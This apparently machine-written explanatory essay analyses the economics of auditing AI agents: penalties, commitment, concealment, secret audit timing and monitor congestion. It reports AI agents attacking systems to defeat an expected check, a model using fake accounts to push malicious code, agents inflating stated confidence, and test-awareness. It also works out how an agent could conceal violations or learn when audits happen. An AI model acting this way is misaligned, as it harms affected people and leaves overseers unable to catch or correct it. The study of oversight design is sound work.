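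Audits can't yet deter AI systems with fines. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson (2026) ask whether agents with money to lose would be more careful, but note that AI agents can't legally hold assets today, so there is "nothing to threaten".

The July incident suggests that the prospect of an audit can change agents' behaviour, though in that case the change was largely for the worse. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them, so they kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader never made such a check.

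A model's answer about how it would respond to a penalty may not match what it would do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied replays of a different security incident, involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model often carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, try to design incentives without knowing an agent's preferences or abilities. An agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, so their incentives have fewer lies to discourage. The approach still assumes that the agent responds to incentives of some kind.

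### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

Even if an agent cares about penalties, raising them may not make it behave better. Suppose it gains 1 from an uncaught violation and loses 4 from a caught one. The company loses 0.1 in staff time on each audit and 1 on each missed violation, while a caught violation does no damage. Both sides choose at the same time, and the company can't commit to a policy beforehand.

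| | Agent stays honest | Agent commits a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Company −0.1, agent 0 | Company −0.1, agent −4 |
| Company doesn't audit | Company 0, agent 0 | Company −1, agent 1 |

If the agent is always honest, the company saves money by not auditing. If the company never audits, the agent does better by committing violations, which makes audits worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

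1. If the company audits with probability p, a violation earns the agent (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p on average. Honesty earns 0, so the agent is indifferent at p = 0.2.
2. If the agent commits a violation with probability v, skipping the audit costs the company v on average. Auditing costs 0.1, so the company is indifferent at v = 0.1.

In general, the audit rate is 1/(1 + f), and the violation rate is the cost of an audit divided by the loss from a missed violation. The penalty f affects only the audit rate. If f rises from 4 to 9, the company audits 10% of outputs instead of 20%, and the agent still commits violations 10% of the time.

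This happens because a heavier penalty would make the agent honest if the audit rate stayed at 20%. The company would then find nothing and audit less until the agent gained from violations again. Cheaper audits do reduce violations. If an audit costs 0.05, the company keeps auditing until the violation rate falls to 5%. Less accurate audits increase violations. If reviewers recognise only half of the violations they read, the equilibrium violation rate doubles to 20% and the audit rate doubles to 40%.

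Commitment removes the paradox. If the company binds itself to audit slightly more than 20% of outputs, the agent does better by staying honest, and the company pays about 0.02 per output instead of 0.1. A heavier penalty now saves the company money without bringing the violations back:

| Penalty | Audit rate | Violations without commitment | Company's cost without commitment | Violations with commitment | Company's cost with commitment |
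|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 19 | 5% | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.005 |

With commitment, the audit rate has to be slightly above the figure in the table.

Keeping such a commitment is hard because the company must keep paying for audits that find nothing. A fixed budget helps within each week, since the staff save nothing by skipping audits. But after a few months without findings, a manager may cut the budget.

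The agent also has to believe the commitment. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* notes that agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of the risk. Deterrence then fades unless agents sometimes see violations get caught. A policy that deters every violation produces no catches, but after each week ends the company could still publish a list of the changes it read.

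### Training a model against an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues study a version of this game in which both sides are AI models that learn from rewards. A "solver" answers questions, and an "auditor" decides which answers to challenge. The solver keeps its gain from a bad answer even when the auditor catches it. With a gain of 1 and a punishment that leaves the solver 4 worse off than a good answer would, the equilibrium audit rate is therefore 1/4 instead of 1/5. The share of bad answers is

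(cost of an audit + penalty for a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

The share of bad answers doesn't depend on the solver's punishment either. If an audit costs the auditor 0.1, catching a bad answer earns it 1 and false alarms carry no penalty, 10% of answers are bad. Doubling the reward for a catch halves that share to 5%.

Models may not settle at this equilibrium as they learn, so Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards during training. Because the models adapt gradually, the developer may be able to keep them near a state in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to intervene.

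An experiment tested this on programming problems, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote a test that it expected the program to fail or accepted the program. After each round of training, an algorithm chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that had recently worked well.

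Over 80 rounds, the share of responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share ended between 59.8% and 62.2% under two fixed reward schemes and when only the solver was trained.

On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% under a fixed reward for correct answers. But it also declined more often and solved fewer problems in total. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost everything.

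The results show that adjusting rewards can make a model less likely to submit wrong code, though each method had only one training run. They are weaker evidence about audits on a fixed budget, because automatic tests checked every program. The main comparison was between ways of setting rewards, not between heavier and lighter penalties, so it didn't test the paradox.

### Rare audits make penalties erratic

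In theory, a developer can audit rarely and make up for it with larger rewards and penalties. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this idea in a system of six language-model agents. Each agent proposes a result and states how confident it is in that result, and the system passes on the two results with the highest stated confidence.

When the models learned that selection would pay, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 22 percentage points, and 96% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a payment for accurate confidence reduced the increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

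The proposed payment scheme cancels the benefit of selection, charges agents for displacing better results, and pays them according to what audits find. If the system audits each result with probability ε, it divides the audit-based payment by ε. At an audit rate of 10%, a payment of 1 becomes a payment of 10 made one time in ten. The average stays the same, so honesty is still the best choice for an agent that cares only about its average payment.

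The payments become much less predictable, though. A payment that would always be 1 under full auditing has a variance of 1/ε − 1 at an audit rate of ε, which is 9 at a rate of 10% and 99 at 1%. In the study's two tasks, auditing at 10% raised the variance to 15.4 and 30.1 times its level under full auditing. At that rate, the system audited none of the six agents in more than half of the rounds.

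The models followed the scheme closely when a tool showed them the average payoff from each report they could make. Their stated confidence then differed from their original estimates by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.325 under the simpler accuracy payment. This is evidence that models can respond to payoffs set out in a task, but not that they would give up another goal to earn them. The scheme also requires the system to have an exact figure for what selection is worth to each agent.

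Erratic penalties are a particular problem in training. Suppose auditors catch 1% of violations, and the penalty for each catch is slightly more than 99 times the reward for an uncaught violation, just enough to make the average reward for violations negative. A training run with 100 violations has a 37% chance of containing no catches, in which case training only reinforces them. If auditors instead catch 20% of violations, a penalty slightly more than 4 times the reward is enough, and the chance of no catches is less than one in a billion.

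### More audits, better concealment

So far, the agent has chosen only whether to commit a violation. Gans and Holden also let it choose how much effort to put into hiding one.

For example, suppose a violation gains the agent 1 if uncaught and costs it 4 if caught. An audit always recognises an open violation. For a cost of 0.3, the agent can conceal it so that an audit recognises it only 25% of the time. These are the agent's average payoffs:

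| Audit rate | Open violation | Concealed violation | Agent's best choice | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.64 | Open violation | 5% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.58 | Concealed violation | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.45 | Concealed violation | 5% |
| 60% | −2 | −0.05 | Honesty | – |

Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads agents that still commit them to conceal more. The chance of catching those agents can then fall, and the harm they do to others can rise. For example, doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% can halve the chance of catching the agent. A company that catches fewer violations after increasing its audits therefore can't tell whether its agent is committing fewer violations or concealing them more.

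The audit rate needed to deter a violation is the agent's gain, net of what it gives up to conceal the violation, divided by the product of the chance that an audit detects the violation and the agent's loss if caught. For the concealed violation, this is 0.7/(0.25 × 5) = 56%, where the 5 is the penalty of 4 plus the lost gain of 1. An open violation would need an audit rate of only 20%, so if the company planned only for open violations, it would audit far too little.

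A heavier penalty still helps as long as some evidence survives. With a penalty of 19, the required audit rate falls to 14%. But if erasing all the evidence reduced the agent's payoff by only 0.3, a concealed violation would leave it with 0.7 whatever the penalty or audit rate. The company would then have to protect its records, increase the payoff lost through concealment, or raise the payoff for honesty to at least 0.7. It could raise the payoff for honesty by giving an agent some credit for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately. That credit must be set carefully, because the solver rewarded for declining gave up on almost everything.

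The draw must also stay secret. Suppose an agent can learn whether the company will audit its next output, but doing so lowers its payoff by 0.3. It would then commit a violation only when no audit was coming, for an average payoff of (1 − p) − 0.3. The company would have to audit at least 70% of outputs to remove this gain, and a heavier penalty wouldn't lower that figure, because the agent would never get caught. Gans and Holden prove that their model also has a minimum audit rate of this kind. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that can find out when they will happen.

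In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree on whether the models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Such awareness would make a model resemble a fully informed adversary.

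Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation in the July incident survived the agents' attempts to alter it. OpenAI controlled both weak points, which were the small sanction and a grader that the agents could learn about because it was fixed in advance.

### Violators that try again

An agent may also respond to being caught by changing its method. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can redesign a harmful practice after a regulator detects it, and the regulator must then detect the new version separately. The firm may comply from the start, do harm until it is first detected, or keep redesigning the practice indefinitely.

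A simplified example shows how this depends on the speed of detection. Suppose the harmful practice earns the firm 1 a week, each detection costs it a sanction of 2, and each redesign costs another 2. A new version is worthwhile only if the firm expects it to last more than four weeks:

| Average time to detect a version | What the firm does | Weeks of harm in a year | Cases in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
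| 10 weeks | Keeps redesigning | 52 | About 5 |
| 5 weeks | Keeps redesigning | 52 | About 10 |
| 2.5 weeks | Stops after the first detection | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 weeks | Complies from the start | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the detection time from ten weeks to five doubles the regulator's workload without reducing the harm. Jin and colleagues call this congestion and find that it can occur until investment in monitoring passes a threshold. The threshold rises if AI makes redesign cheaper for the firm. With a redesign cost of 0.2 instead of 2, the firm would keep going even if detection took only 2.5 weeks. Redesign may be even easier for a coding agent that can rewrite a rejected change in minutes, so a company is unlikely to deter it by simply asking it to try again.

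Congestion matters most when people have to review what an automated monitor flags. Jin and colleagues find that the monitor's false-alarm rate is then as important as its ability to detect violations. Suppose ten of the software company's 1,000 changes are violations, and the staff can read 50 of the flagged changes, chosen at random. If the monitor flags 90% of violations and 5% of clean changes, it produces about 59 flags, and the staff catch 7.7 violations on average. If it flags every violation but also 10% of clean changes, it produces 109 flags, and the staff catch only 4.6 violations on average.
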